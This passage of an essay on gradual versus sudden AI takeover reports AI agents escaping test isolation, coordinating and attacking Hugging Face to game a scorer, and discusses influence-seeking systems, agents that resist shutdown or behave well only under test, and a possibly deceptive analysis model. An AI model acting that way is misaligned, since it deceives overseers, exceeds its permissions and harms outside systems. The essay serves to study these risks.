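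### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks both accounts are unlikely because they treat people as onlookers. He objects that every feedback loop in them makes the danger worse. For instance, companies grow rich from AI and lobby for more of it, or distrust causes instability, which causes more distrust. Real societies also have feedback that reduces the danger, as when job losses anger workers, who then organise and force a change of policy.

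Jedlička's historical examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. He sees early signs of similar resistance today. Hollywood writers struck in 2023 for rules on the use of AI, and other opponents of AI have gone on hunger strike or tried to corrupt training data. Many of those whose jobs are now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than weavers were. He imagines politics dividing between "AI-loyalists", whose income depends on the technology, and radicals who have lost work or freedom because of it.

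Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be uniform across the world, because the European Union has stronger worker protections than the United States and China's government controls its companies more tightly. People react to what they expect as well as to what has happened. A rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money, but a warning about AI might prevent what it predicts. He uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which the expectation of superhuman AI changes society enough to redirect AI's development, possibly before such AI exists.

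His criticism is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues. Conflict plays little part in their scenario, but they do explain why people wouldn't coordinate. They discuss strikes, boycotts, regulation and revolution, and argue that each gets weaker as AI replaces people, since a strike is useless if nobody needs the strikers, and a revolt is less likely to succeed if the police are machines. AI-shaped media might also make it harder for people to agree on what to do.

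The disagreement is about timing. Hollywood writers had leverage in 2023 because studios couldn't make programmes without them. In the invented country, a general strike in year 5 would still threaten about half of the government's income. If people resist that early, they may prevent the later stages, in which resistance is hopeless. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect early resistance, and Kulveit and colleagues don't show that it would fail.

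But resistance may fail. Jedlička concedes that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived, and that suppressing a revolt can strengthen the order the revolt was meant to overturn. The divergence between countries that he describes makes a single worldwide outcome less likely, but it also creates rivalry between states, which would put a country that held back at a disadvantage. He doesn't claim to predict what will happen, and he accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest suddenly broke out.

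If he is right, a slow transfer of power could be much more violent than its name suggests. Some people would die in conflicts between supporters and opponents of AI, even if no AI system attacked anyone.

### The argument reaches the industry

By late 2026, the idea of gradual disempowerment had spread well beyond researchers. On October 19, CBS News covered it in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, with a headline suggesting that it might be the hardest scenario to stop. One researcher called it "a civilization-scale problem".

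Three days later, Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI and a former White House adviser on AI, gave a lecture on a similar subject at Harvard. In November the lecture became an essay, OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, which carries a note that the views are his own. The title refers to an assumption that Ball finds common in the AI industry but rarely hears anyone defend openly. The assumption is that people will inevitably give up their leading role in the world, or at least that nobody can easily describe a future with superintelligent machines in which people keep it.

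Ball's reasoning resembles that of Kulveit and colleagues. He imagines a company whose AI systems do nearly everything better than people, so human managers only slow it down and have every reason to step back. If this happened across the economy, markets might come to serve machines more than people, without any AI rebelling or any owner wanting it.

He rejects this future without relying on the claim that AI lacks real understanding, which he thinks will become outdated. He argues that people built civilisation and are entitled to keep directing it, and that a citizen doesn't lose her standing because her neighbour has better judgement. This argument gives a reason why people should keep control but doesn't explain how they could.

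The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, a critical report of the lecture, describes his proposals, which include clearer limits on powerful systems, restricting some knowledge of AI to a trusted few, and perhaps nationalising the industry. The critic objects that this would give a handful of companies a monopoly. Kulveit and colleagues' worry about shifted burdens also applies, since ordinary people would depend on the trusted few.

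The dispute became more personal around Thanksgiving. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* quotes an Axios report that executives at other companies were criticising the idea that humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI. They believed this view was common inside Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that "turning over governance to AI is a terrible idea". He distinguished governing from tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, which he thought AI could often do from start to finish.

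That distinction is sensible for any single task, but Kulveit and colleagues consider what happens when millions of tasks pass to AI, including the ones that gave people their income and their influence over governments.

The blogger thezvi, in *Being Against Handoverism*, reproduces Amodei's reply in full and reports that the alignment researchers Jan Leike and Boaz Barak also want people to stay in control. He believes them but thinks that none of the companies knows how to keep people in control except by not building superintelligent AI. He also quotes an OpenAI employee who says that "it is easy to be against handoff in principle" but that organisations end up giving more and more of themselves to the technology.

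All this partly supports Jedlička, because people are debating the danger before it arrives. But the debate may not have changed anything. Executives can sincerely oppose a handover and still automate their own companies because their rivals are doing so.

### How much people have already handed over

Anthropic says that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself* cites the August figure and an earlier one, that AI wrote over 80% of the company's new code by May. People still supervised the work that Claude led. Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading each piece of work, and a company that builds AI is likely to rely on it sooner than a bank or a ministry would. The August figure is good evidence that delegation can grow quickly in one unusual workplace, but it provides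 little evidence about the rest of the economy.

*AI as Normal Technology* makes the opposing case that AI methods may advance quickly, but useful products and their adoption will take much longer, so large economic effects will take decades. People and organisations would stay in charge, and controlling AI would become a growing part of many jobs. Anthropic's numbers don't refute this, because they come from a developer using its own product. But they don't fit well with the idea that people will mainly move into supervision, unless that supervision has value.

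Having the final say over AI may not give people much control. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* points out that AI works too fast for people to check it properly, and that people tend to trust machines even after a warning. In an experiment at Volvo Cars, almost 30% of participants let a semi-autonomous car drive into an object on the road. In July 2026, AI agents broke out of a test environment at OpenAI and attacked outside systems. According to National Law Review, OpenAI didn't notice until one of the targets began tracking the attack.

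RAND Corporation researcher Benjamin Boudreaux suggests better measures in Homeland Security News Wire's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*. Organisations could record how often people override an AI recommendation, how long they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the AI handles. The trend would matter more than any single value. But a falling rate of overrides could mean either that people had stopped paying attention or that the recommendations had improved.

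Boudreaux himself describes a loss of control that the override rate would not detect, which he calls agenda control. For example, an AI system might discard seven of ten plans for a new road and show an official the remaining three. The official makes the final decision and can overrule the system's recommendation, but never learns that the other seven plans existed.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looked for "situational disempowerment" in real conversations with chatbots. A user is situationally disempowered if they come away with a distorted view of reality, or make judgements or take actions that don't reflect their own values. Following an AI's advice doesn't count by itself. According to onepercentrule, in *AI Is A Medium And It Will Change Us*, researchers at Anthropic examined 1.5 million conversations. *Who's in Charge?* links situational disempowerment to gradual disempowerment through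 competition. If teams of people and AI produce work that reflects human values less well but still outperform people working alone, a growing share of important work will drift away from those values. The study treats gradual disempowerment as a more permanent and structural condition, so its results don't measure how far that has gone.

Nobody has yet measured gradual disempowerment for a whole society. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major company decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of new laws. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, wants the American government to get reports on how much of AI development the companies have automated. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that researchers still lack a formal framework that defines gradual disempowerment, even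 for military systems, where it is unusually clear who gives the orders.

### Time to act, but no obvious moment

A 20-year takeover leaves time to elect different governments and learn from countries that do better. But people are most able to act when they have the least reason to. In year 5 of the invented example, the government's revenue has grown by a quarter, and most people have lost nothing they would strike over. By year 20, they may have good reason to strike, but the government hardly needs them. Going back also gets harder, because few people still know how to do the work and the country would have to give up half its revenue or more. No single year stands out as the one when people lost control. Boudreaux similarly warns that handing over decisions might feel like "a convenience, a relief".

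Someone who would fight an army of robots might not object to a cheaper insurance policy, or to the many similar bargains that follow. A gradual pace therefore helps only if people decide beforehand what would count as going too far. Kulveit and colleagues list finding such thresholds as one of the main research problems, and nobody has solved it.

The invented country could pass a law in year 0 that required a referendum on further automation as soon as people provided less than half of the government's revenue. The vote would come in the sixth year. People might well vote to continue, because the economy would be growing and rival countries would still be automating. But at that point they could still deprive the government of nearly half its revenue by refusing to work.

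## Whether it matters that many AI systems share the power

Gradual disempowerment involves many AI systems, while sudden takeover is usually described as the work of one, so if people fared better in the gradual case, the reason might be the number of systems rather than the pace. A dozen rival systems might restrain each other, which would protect people, or they might compete so hard that none could spare anyone without falling behind.

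### Why rivals might keep the law

Matthew Barnett argues that a misaligned AI system has a clear reason to conquer the world only if it is far stronger than everyone else combined, including other AI systems. If capabilities grow gradually, no system may be that strong for a long time. Until one is, trade would usually be safer than conquest, as Bales also suggests, and each system would want laws to protect it from its rivals.

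Those laws could benefit people even if no AI system cared about people. Suppose ten AI systems each own 9% of the world's wealth and people own the remaining 10%. If the systems seized everything people had and split it equally, each would rise from 9% to 10%. But they would also have shown that a majority can rob a minority, and any of them might be the next victim. A system that saw more than a 10% chance of losing everything as a result would do better to leave people alone.

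The temptation to rob people shrinks as they own a smaller share. If they owned only 1%, each system would gain a tenth of a percentage point, and a 1% risk of being robbed next would cancel that out. Barnett similarly argues that Jeff Bezos has no reason to rob a minimum-wage worker. He adds that AI systems would become obsolete as newer ones appeared, so they might value laws that protect owners who can no longer compete.

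All this assumes that robbing people would make AI systems less safe from each other, and it might not. On the Great Plains in the 1870s, a man who stole another hunter's hides risked prison, but the slaughter of millions of bison did not weaken anyone's claim to his own hides. People would have a real advantage over bison because they would start out inside the legal system, but AI systems could still come to agree that it covered only them.

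Rival powers have made agreements like this about other people. At the Berlin Conference of 1884 and 1885, European governments settled rules for claiming African territory, partly to avoid fighting each other over it. No African ruler took part. Europe's division into competing states didn't protect African states, because the Europeans could settle their differences by dividing African land among themselves.

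Barnett doubts that AI systems would unite against people, because the systems' aims would conflict. This is reasonable as long as people are useful allies to some systems against others. Critics reply that a misaligned system might obey the law only while breaking it was dangerous, and that systems strong enough to take over together would have little reason to include people in their agreement.

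### A race that leaves no room for mercy

In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt lists a race between several AI systems as one case in which the short delay needed to spare people would no longer be a minor loss to an AI.

Suppose two equally strong AI systems, A and B, would both like people to survive. Each can either pause building for 30 days to move people into shelters or keep building. Industrial output doubles every ten days, so if only one system pauses, the other becomes eight times as large and ends up with 89% of all resources. People survive only if both systems pause, and each system values their survival as much as an extra 1% of resources. The table gives A's payoff followed by B's.

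| | B pauses | B keeps building |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 51, 51 | 11, 89 |
| A keeps building | 89, 11 | 50, 50 |

If B pauses, A gets 89 by building and 51 by pausing. If B builds, A gets 50 by building and 11 by pausing. Building is better for A either way, and B faces the same choice. In this prisoner's dilemma, both systems build and people die, although each system would have got more if both had paused.

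Pausing could be worthwhile for A only if A valued people's survival at more than 39% of all resources and trusted B to pause too. Greenblatt counts a system as strongly motivated if it would give up more than a thousandth of its resources for people, and he puts the chance of that at perhaps 30%. But a thousandth is far below what A would have to be willing to give up to pause in this race.

The numbers are invented and depend heavily on how fast industry grows. If output doubled once a year, a 30-day head start would give the system that kept building only about 51.4% of resources. Valuing people's survival at 1.5% would then be enough for a system that trusted its rival. So a race between many systems is much more dangerous when growth is very fast.

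The systems could escape the dilemma by making an agreement that each could check and enforce. AI systems may be good at this, and Barnett expects some of them to coordinate much better than people do. But the same skill would help them agree to divide up what people own. Spreading power among many systems protects people best if the systems can agree to slow down but can't agree to exclude people, and it is hard to see why systems that could make the first agreement couldn't make the second.

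An agreement would also have to cover nearly all the systems. Greenblatt points out that if even some systems wanted to expand quickly, they would do so unless the others coordinated with them or fought them. He also says that the more rogue systems there are, the more likely it is that one of them would gain from causing mass death, such as through a pandemic. If each of 50 systems independently had a 2% chance of being in that position, there would be a 64% chance that at least one was.

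Other AI systems might try to stop a pandemic if they needed people as workers, customers or allies. But the disease wouldn't infect them, so they would have less reason to step in as they came to need people less.

The 64% also assumes that the 50 systems differ from each other. If they were copies of one model in similar circumstances, the chance that any of them would gain from mass death might be closer to 2%, but if one would gain, all 50 would gain at the same time.

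### Selection for systems that spread

The payoff table treats the two systems' aims as fixed. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, expects competition to change them. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argues that selection works on anything that meets three conditions: individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. AI agents would meet all three, because companies adapt them to different jobs, build new versions from old ones and copy whatever does well.

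Hendrycks compares an agent ordered never to break the law with one that only has to avoid getting caught. The less scrupulous agent has more options, so it will sometimes earn more, and other companies will copy it. Suppose 1% of agents are like this, and their ratio to the rest grows by 5% each generation. Even if nobody wanted it, they would make up half of all agents after about 94 generations, which would take less than two years if companies replaced their agents every week.

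He calls such agents selfish, meaning only that they behave in ways that help them spread at others' expense. An agent that is hard to switch off is selfish in this sense, because it will outlast agents that are easy to switch off. In the extreme case, AI systems that could edit their own values would drop any slight concern for people, along with every other value except spreading, since any system that kept other values would fall behind.

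However, selection removes a trait quickly only if the trait is a large disadvantage. If sparing people slowed a system's growth by a billionth in each generation, selection would need around a billion generations to make much difference. In a close race, a system that spared people might lose most of what it could have had, and selection could remove that kindness almost at once. Hendrycks's argument is therefore strongest under the same conditions that make the prisoner's dilemma deadly.

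Selection also depends on who is choosing. People bred dogs to be friendlier than wolves, and customers and regulators could likewise favour agents that are honest and easy to shut down. Hendrycks answers that agents could behave well only while being tested, like the Volkswagen cars whose software reduced emissions during official tests. Researchers eventually caught Volkswagen, so cheating is risky while people can detect it. Detecting it would be much harder for people once AI systems were choosing and building their own successors.

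A single system with no rivals would face little of this pressure and might keep whatever concern for people it started with. That is an argument for concentrated power, at least if the system cares about people to begin with. Hendrycks thinks a world with only one advanced system is unlikely, because armies, companies and individuals want agents suited to their own purposes.

### A slow loss that ends abruptly

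*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes a takeover that is slow and dispersed for years, then abruptly stops being either. The account begins with the gap between what people want and what they can easily measure. For example, a city can easily count only the burglaries that people report. If it trains AI systems to lower that count, they may discourage people from reporting burglaries, because this can work as well as preventing burglaries and costs less.

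Christiano imagines the same thing happening throughout society. Companies increasingly profit by manipulating customers and regulators. Investors grow rich on paper, while their advisers mislead them about what their money is achieving. At first, people notice the problems and choose better measures. Eventually the economy becomes too complicated for that, so they need other AI systems to correct the first ones, and these pursue easily measured goals too. Most people do get richer for a while, and well-informed people disagree about whether anything is wrong.

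In Christiano's scenario, the abrupt part of the takeover comes from AI systems that try to gain influence. Training may not remove such a system, since performing well in training is a good way to gain influence. The system might then be helpful for years, because being useful brings it money, access and trust. Small failures would occur from time to time. If developers dealt with these well early on, Christiano warns, there might be no medium-sized failure to alarm people before the catastrophe.

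Good behaviour would stop benefiting AI systems once society depended so heavily on automation that it couldn't recover from many systems failing together. Suppose the authorities can shut down five rogue systems at a time. While only one or two misbehave, they get caught, and the rest have reason to behave. If a war or cyberattack causes five to misbehave at once, a sixth can misbehave without being shut down, and so can others after it. The systems don't need to coordinate, because each is responding to the same opportunity.

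Christiano calls this a correlated automation failure. He expects a great deal of destruction, after which the remaining influence-seeking systems would probably be too capable for people to remove. He also describes a nonviolent version, in which military leaders issue an order and find that their automated forces ignore it.

In the discussion of *What failure looks like*, the researcher Richard Ngo objected that the most influential AI systems would have the most to lose from a collapse, so they should want to police each other. He argued that simultaneous coups by all the world's leaders aren't likely just because the world might not recover from them. Wei Dai replied that in early twentieth-century China, many military commanders became warlords at around the same time without any strong agreement to do so.

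Ngo's argument is convincing while institutions are strong, because powerful AI systems then benefit from protecting them. China's warlords emerged when the central government was already collapsing, and a commander who stayed loyal risked losing everything to a disloyal rival. A long period of good behaviour among AI systems would therefore be weak evidence of how they would behave in a crisis.

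Christiano suggested that machines might take control by force only a year or so after people lost the ability to steer society. If he is right, a slow transfer of power to many systems can be the first stage of a sudden takeover, and any estimate of the harm from the slow transfer should include deaths in the takeover.

If many AI systems share power, a takeover could also be incomplete. Carl Shulman imagined AI systems taking over the United States and China while Japan's AI systems remained under human control. If the powers were evenly matched, both the AI-controlled and human-controlled states might survive. People in Japan would still govern themselves, which no one could do if a single system had taken over the world.

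### The Hugging Face incident

Christiano expected that if AI capabilities rose very fast, the same problems would appear inside an AI company rather than across the world. Something similar happened on a much smaller scale at OpenAI in July 2026. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reconstructed it from messages and transcripts in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt took part in the investigation.

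OpenAI was running computer-security tests on tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from each other. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Roughly 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Of 533 agents that had been in contact for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part.

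Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible by mistake, and they were looking for a way to pass anyway. They could already produce the right answers by cheating, but they believed an automated scorer would check how they got them. OpenAI hadn't set up any such check. METR used AI to sort the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, and many had several reasons for joining.

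| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Gaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Carrying out another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators had no time to check these classifications in detail, but other evidence also points to cooperation. Agents shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and some risked failing their own tests to get information for the group. METR didn't notice any of them trying to benefit from the others' work without contributing. Many recognised that the attack was outside their instructions, but this very rarely stopped them, although one agent decided not to take part.

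The incident shows that separate AI agents can end up working on a joint project that nobody authorised, even when their developer has tried to keep them apart. It also shows that a large group can acquire leaders. One agent with an unusually large budget sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and the recipients often passed work on to others.

However, most of the 1,200 agents were probably copies of the same model and had similar aims. A summary of the investigation by Greenblatt (2026) reports that the main model involved was an internal one and that another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. The incident therefore hardly tests Barnett's argument, which is about systems with conflicting aims. But it does suggest that a million agents running on one model might disperse power much less than one would expect from their number.

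The agents also showed no sign of seeking lasting power. They wanted to pass their tests, and Greenblatt writes that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. The investigation did not examine whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. Still, Platformer quotes Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, as writing that the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", by a route in which agents first take over an AI company. METR did not record taking over OpenAI as one of the agents' motives, so her estimate rests on how quickly such behaviour might become more ambitious.

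The investigation illustrates a problem with relying on AI systems to police each other. The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyze it. They noticed no specific lies in its analysis, but according to Platformer, they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them, and they weren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

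## A peaceful handover by law and trade

Matthew Barnett expects rival AI systems to prefer trade to conquest, and thinks it would probably be good if they came to run the world that way. In a comment on *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, a page of Kulveit's brief notes, he distinguishes violent disempowerment, where AI systems take power by force, from peaceful or voluntary disempowerment, where people willingly transfer it through legal and economic processes. He calls violent disempowerment morally bad and expects peaceful disempowerment to be good or at least neutral. If he is right, one takeover could be far worse than another even if both left people with equally little power.

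Barnett co-founded an AI start-up and wants AI development to go faster, mainly because he expects it to save billions of lives through medical breakthroughs. He considers a violent takeover possible but unlikely.

In that comment, disempowerment counts as peaceful because of how power changes hands. Barnett's *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* (2025) also considers the result, and doesn't count a handover as peaceful if AI systems heat the atmosphere until people die, steal everything people own, or subvert politics so completely that people lose all their rights.

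The essay's definition protects Barnett's conclusion by excluding the worst outcomes. Suppose AI-run companies buy most of a country's farmland at fair prices, and its people later starve. This would be a peaceful handover under the comment's definition, but not under the essay's, because it ended in catastrophe. A critic raised a similar case, in which AI systems bribe politicians to legalise heat pollution and then boil the oceans. Barnett said he would count that as violent and unlawful. The critic replied that people don't usually call pollution violent, and that lawful lobbying might work as well as bribery.

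Everyone in this debate would object to mass starvation even if it came about legally. It is more useful to ask how likely people would be to keep living well after lawfully giving up power.

### Why losing power might not hurt people

Barnett is optimistic mainly because growth can make people richer even as their share of wealth shrinks (relative disempowerment). In a comment on Dung's paper, he complained that "disempowerment" could describe a world where people receive less than 1% of all income but live very well. Elsewhere he compares this outcome with immigration, which can reduce existing citizens' influence while making them better off.

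Ian Turner, a commenter on Kulveit and colleagues' paper, asked what people could trade once machines did nearly everything better. Barnett answered that they could trade what they owned, as pensioners do. He expects people to live on interest, dividends, asset sales, welfare payments, donations and help from relatives. Some would still work in jobs such as childcare, where customers might prefer a human.

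Barnett also thinks legal rights would make AI systems safer. In *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), he argued that a misaligned system with a lawful way to pursue its aims would have less reason to deceive people or escape. Guive Assadi made a related case in episode 48 of the podcast AXRP (2026). He would let AI systems earn wages, refuse tasks, sign contracts and own property such as land or shares, but only if their goals stayed consistent from one situation to the next, which he didn't think was true of current systems.

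Barnett argues that AI systems may matter morally in their own right. Parents let children grow up, gain power and pursue their own aims, and he sees no reason to refuse a sufficiently sophisticated AI the same freedom just because it isn't biological. He asks readers to imagine genetically engineered people whose makers allowed them to exist only as servants and rewrote their minds if they wanted anything else. He thinks most people would be horrified by this, and that AI developers plan something similar.

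He leans towards preference utilitarianism, the view that what matters morally is whether beings get what they want. One commenter objected that an AI could be very capable without being conscious, in which case satisfying its preferences might be worth nothing. Another thought that AI systems trained to be obedient would sign their rights back to the company that made them, so the company would in effect own whatever the AI legally owned.

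The moral standing of AI is a good reason to care how a takeover turns out for AI systems, but a poor reason to prefer a peaceful one. If a flourishing AI civilisation would be valuable, it would be valuable after either a peaceful handover or a violent seizure of power. The case for the peaceful route therefore still depends mostly on what happens to people.

### The aristocrats of industrialising England

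Barnett cites the landowning aristocracy, which lost influence during the Industrial Revolution, as an example of how a group can lose power without suffering. He used the comparison in his January 2025 essay, crediting a writer called Beren, and repeated it three weeks later in the discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*. He argues that many aristocrats invested in industry and grew richer, and that even those who didn't could live comfortably, because most of the new wealth didn't come at their expense.

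Kulveit and colleagues use the same aristocrats as a warning, and one of them, David Duvenaud, repeated it in an interview with Robert Wiblin.

Records of what British peers left when they died give Barnett some support. *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022) found that peers' average wealth held up through the late nineteenth century, even relative to other people's, despite a depression in farming. *A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018* (Bond and Morton, 2024) dates the start of the decline to after the First World War. According to The Conversation's *The British aristocracy*, the average fell from over £20 million in today's money early in the twentieth century to about £5 million after the Second World War, then recovered to nearly £15 million in the decade after 2008. Peers have stayed, on average, in the richest 1% of the population.

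So industrialisation didn't impoverish the peers, at least in the period the records cover. Their wealth later fell by about three quarters, which *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth* attributes largely to postwar politics and taxation. By then the House of Lords had lost its power to block a budget. Some of the recorded fall is probably tax avoidance, since the records leave out family trusts. But the aristocrats still lost political power first and much of their money decades later. This is a problem for Barnett, because it suggests that a comfortable first generation after a handover would be weak evidence that people were safe.

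England is also a favourable example. In Russia, nobles lost their estates without compensation after the 1917 revolution, and many fled or died. English industrialists also needed things that aristocrats owned, such as the coal under their land, and they needed the same food and air as the aristocrats. AI systems wouldn't need food or breathable air, so they would have less reason to preserve either.

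The comparison with rich aristocratic landowners also suits only people who already have land and shares. The poorer half of humanity owns about 2% of the world's private wealth. A tenant farmer who lost her income in the 1870s couldn't have lived on dividends, as a rich landowner could.

Lukas Finnveden raised a different problem in the discussion of *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*. The people who overtook the aristocrats earned their wealth through wages, but AI systems might never earn more than their upkeep, because anyone could make more copies willing to work for less. People start out with all the wealth, and he didn't see how AI systems would acquire it. Barnett replied that freed slaves had gained some independence through paid work without starting capital, and that AI wages might stay higher for a while. If Finnveden is right, the wealth would stay with people, mainly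 the owners of AI systems.

Barnett has also compared people today with hunter-gatherers, who might have seen farming as a threat to everything that mattered. The comparison fits his view that outcomes for newcomers matter too, but it offers little reassurance about the group that gives way. Ancient DNA suggests that farmers who reached Britain about 6,000 years ago almost entirely replaced the hunter-gatherers there.

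### Would AI systems trade with people?

*We Don't Trade With Ants* (Katja Grace, 2023) argues that humans don't trade with ants because we can't communicate with them, a barrier that wouldn't exist between humans and AI. The paper responds to people who cite ants to dismiss the idea of trade with a far more capable AI. Ants could do plenty of useful work, such as cleaning the insides of pipes or carrying glue to a crack in a wall. People can't get most of this work by force, since killing the ants would leave the pipe dirty.

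She estimates what such work would cost. A million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day, or about $3 worth of sugar, so she allows $5 to tempt them away from foraging. A colony that takes three weeks to strip a 1.5-kilogram carcass moves about 70 grams a day, more than the crumbs she would expect on the floor of a small cafeteria. A human cleaner costs about $35 an hour. Both sides could gain from a trade, but people can't tell the ants what they want or promise to pay them, and ants may lack the memory to keep a promise.

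If people could communicate even a very simple offer to ants, such as a plate of honey in the garden in exchange for leaving the kitchen, they would have less reason to poison them. AI systems can already talk to people, so Grace thinks the comparison with ants fails.

People do trade with at least one wild animal. In parts of Africa, a bird called the greater honeyguide leads hunters to bees' nests and eats the wax they leave after taking the honey. This trade needs only a few signals, as Grace would expect. But the stronger side sets the terms. Hadza hunters in Tanzania often hide or burn the leftover wax, which keeps the bird hungry and willing to guide them again.

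One of Grace's critics noted that humans communicate fairly well with dogs, yet own and breed them instead of trading with them. Communication removes one obstacle to trade, but a much stronger party may still prefer to control the weaker one.

Grace herself sees a more serious difference between ants and people. Ants can do things people can't, whereas AI systems may eventually do everything people can. People would then be less useful to AI systems than talking ants would be to people. She adds that this might happen long after AI becomes very powerful, which would leave people time to fill niches.

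Once their labour had lost its value, people could still offer their property or agree not to get in the way. That agreement would be worth only as much as the trouble it saved. If poisoning the ants costs $10, paying them $2 in honey is a good deal, but if the price of poison falls to $1, it isn't. Similarly, people could demand less for their cooperation as AI systems found cheaper ways to overcome resistance. Another critic pointed out that some people would break the bargain or sabotage it, so a deal with humanity might not bring AI systems peace.

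### Selling the farmland

People would still have property to trade after they could no longer trade their labour, but they could lose it lawfully. A commenter, loic, asked Barnett what would happen if AI systems bought farmland and used it for something else, until large numbers of people could no longer provide for themselves. Someone else suggested that AI systems might end up with all the rights to water. Barnett agreed that it would be bad if many people became destitute and died, whether humans or AI systems caused it. He thought this was unlikely, because AI would create so much wealth that providing for everybody would be easy.

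Turner asked whether AI systems would earn higher returns than people and eventually own nearly all capital. People could buy shares in companies run by AI systems, so they wouldn't need to be equally good investors. But people have to spend some of their returns on living, while AI systems might reinvest almost everything. Suppose people's wealth grows by 5% a year after spending and AI systems' wealth grows by 15%.

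| Year | People's wealth | AI systems' wealth | People's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| 25 | 305 | 329 | 48% |
| 50 | 1,032 | 10,837 | 9% |
| 75 | 3,495 | 356,730 | 1% |

After 75 years, people are 39 times as rich as they were at the start, as Barnett would expect, but total wealth has grown about 3,600-fold. If land prices rose in step with total wealth, savings that could once have bought 100 hectares would buy only about one, even after growing 39-fold. A family that owned its farm throughout might be fine if it could pay the taxes on such valuable land, but a family that rented would be in trouble unless new methods of growing food needed very little land.

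By the same figures, a small tax would be enough to look after everyone. A yearly tax of 0.1% on the wealth of AI systems would raise 357 units in year 75, nearly four times everything people owned at the start. Barnett is right that such a world would have enough resources to prevent poverty, so any poverty would result from people being unable to levy the tax.

This is why the objection about bargaining power is stronger than the one about scarcity. In the same discussion, a critic argued that society shouldn't make more than 90% of people depend on welfare or charity to survive. Jobs reserved for humans would employ hardly anyone, and people who depended on charity would have nothing to withhold if it stopped. Barnett's reply about abundance doesn't fully answer this, because the laws he relies on would have to keep protecting people who were no longer useful.

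### Can people consent to a result nobody chose?

In a lawful handover, people might agree to every bargain they make without anyone agreeing to the overall result. Imagine a town of 1,000 households that each own a farm. An AI-run company offers each household $50,000 more than it thinks its land is worth. Each sale also costs every other household $100, because the school loses pupils and the town loses influence. A household that sells therefore gains $50,000, while its neighbours lose $99,900 in total. If all 1,000 households sell, each ends up $49,900 worse off.

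Every sale was voluntary, and each household was better off selling whatever the others did. The households could have avoided the loss by voting to limit sales, so individual consent to each sale cannot replace a collective decision.

A change isn't illegitimate just because people didn't collectively consent to it. Nobody voted for the Industrial Revolution or the decline of small shops. People mostly accept such changes, partly because they can respond to them afterwards, as Victorian reformers did with laws on factory work. A complete handover to AI would be different because it would take away people's power to respond.

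A group can lose a great deal under laws that others write, as Native American tribes did with their land. From 1887, the United States divided much of the land that tribes held in common into individual plots. Tribal land fell from about 138 million acres to 48 million by 1934. Some owners sold their plots, others lost them through fraud or unpaid taxes, and the government sold large areas it had declared surplus. The tribes had little say in the policy, so this was much less voluntary than the handover Barnett has in mind. Congress ended the policy in 1934 but returned little of the land.

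People born after a handover would have even less say. Thomas Jefferson wrote in 1789 that the earth belongs to the living, and he suggested that every law should expire after 19 years. Under that rule, a handover would need to be renewed about once a generation. But Barnett wants AI systems to have rights they can rely on, because a system that expects to lose its property at the next election has less reason to give up plans for a violent takeover. Making those rights more reliable would also make it harder for later generations to revoke them.

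People could instead lease land and authority to AI systems for a fixed period. Britain leased most of Hong Kong's territory from China for 99 years in 1898, and returned it when the lease ended in 1997. By then China was strong enough to insist on its return, but people whose power had declined throughout the lease might not be strong enough to do the same.

Consent is also worth less if the other side has shaped what people want. *Against Willing Servitude* (Bales, 2024) argues that designing AI systems with moral status to serve people willingly would violate the systems' autonomy. The same reasoning should apply to people whose wishes AI systems had shaped. A critic of Barnett imagined AI inventing an ideology so persuasive that people chose to starve in order to feed the growing robot economy. Barnett answered that propaganda is very hard to distinguish from good-faith persuasion in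 speculative cases, so he prefers to concentrate on force. That is reasonable, but if people often can't tell the two apart, the absence of force doesn't show that they consented.

### Wrongful takeovers and harmful ones

A takeover can wrong people without making them poorer or less safe. If AI systems seized every government overnight, hurt nobody and made everyone rich, they would still have taken power that wasn't theirs. A takeover could also ruin people even if nobody broke a promise or stole anything.

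| | People live well afterwards | People end up destitute |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems take power by force | a wrong, with less harm | a wrong and a great harm |
| People hand power over lawfully | what Barnett expects | loic's farmland case |

Barnett's moral objection is mainly to force. Kulveit and colleagues care more about whether people can still get what they need and influence what happens, however they lost power. Barnett also calls the farmland case bad, so part of the disagreement is only about whether to call that case peaceful.

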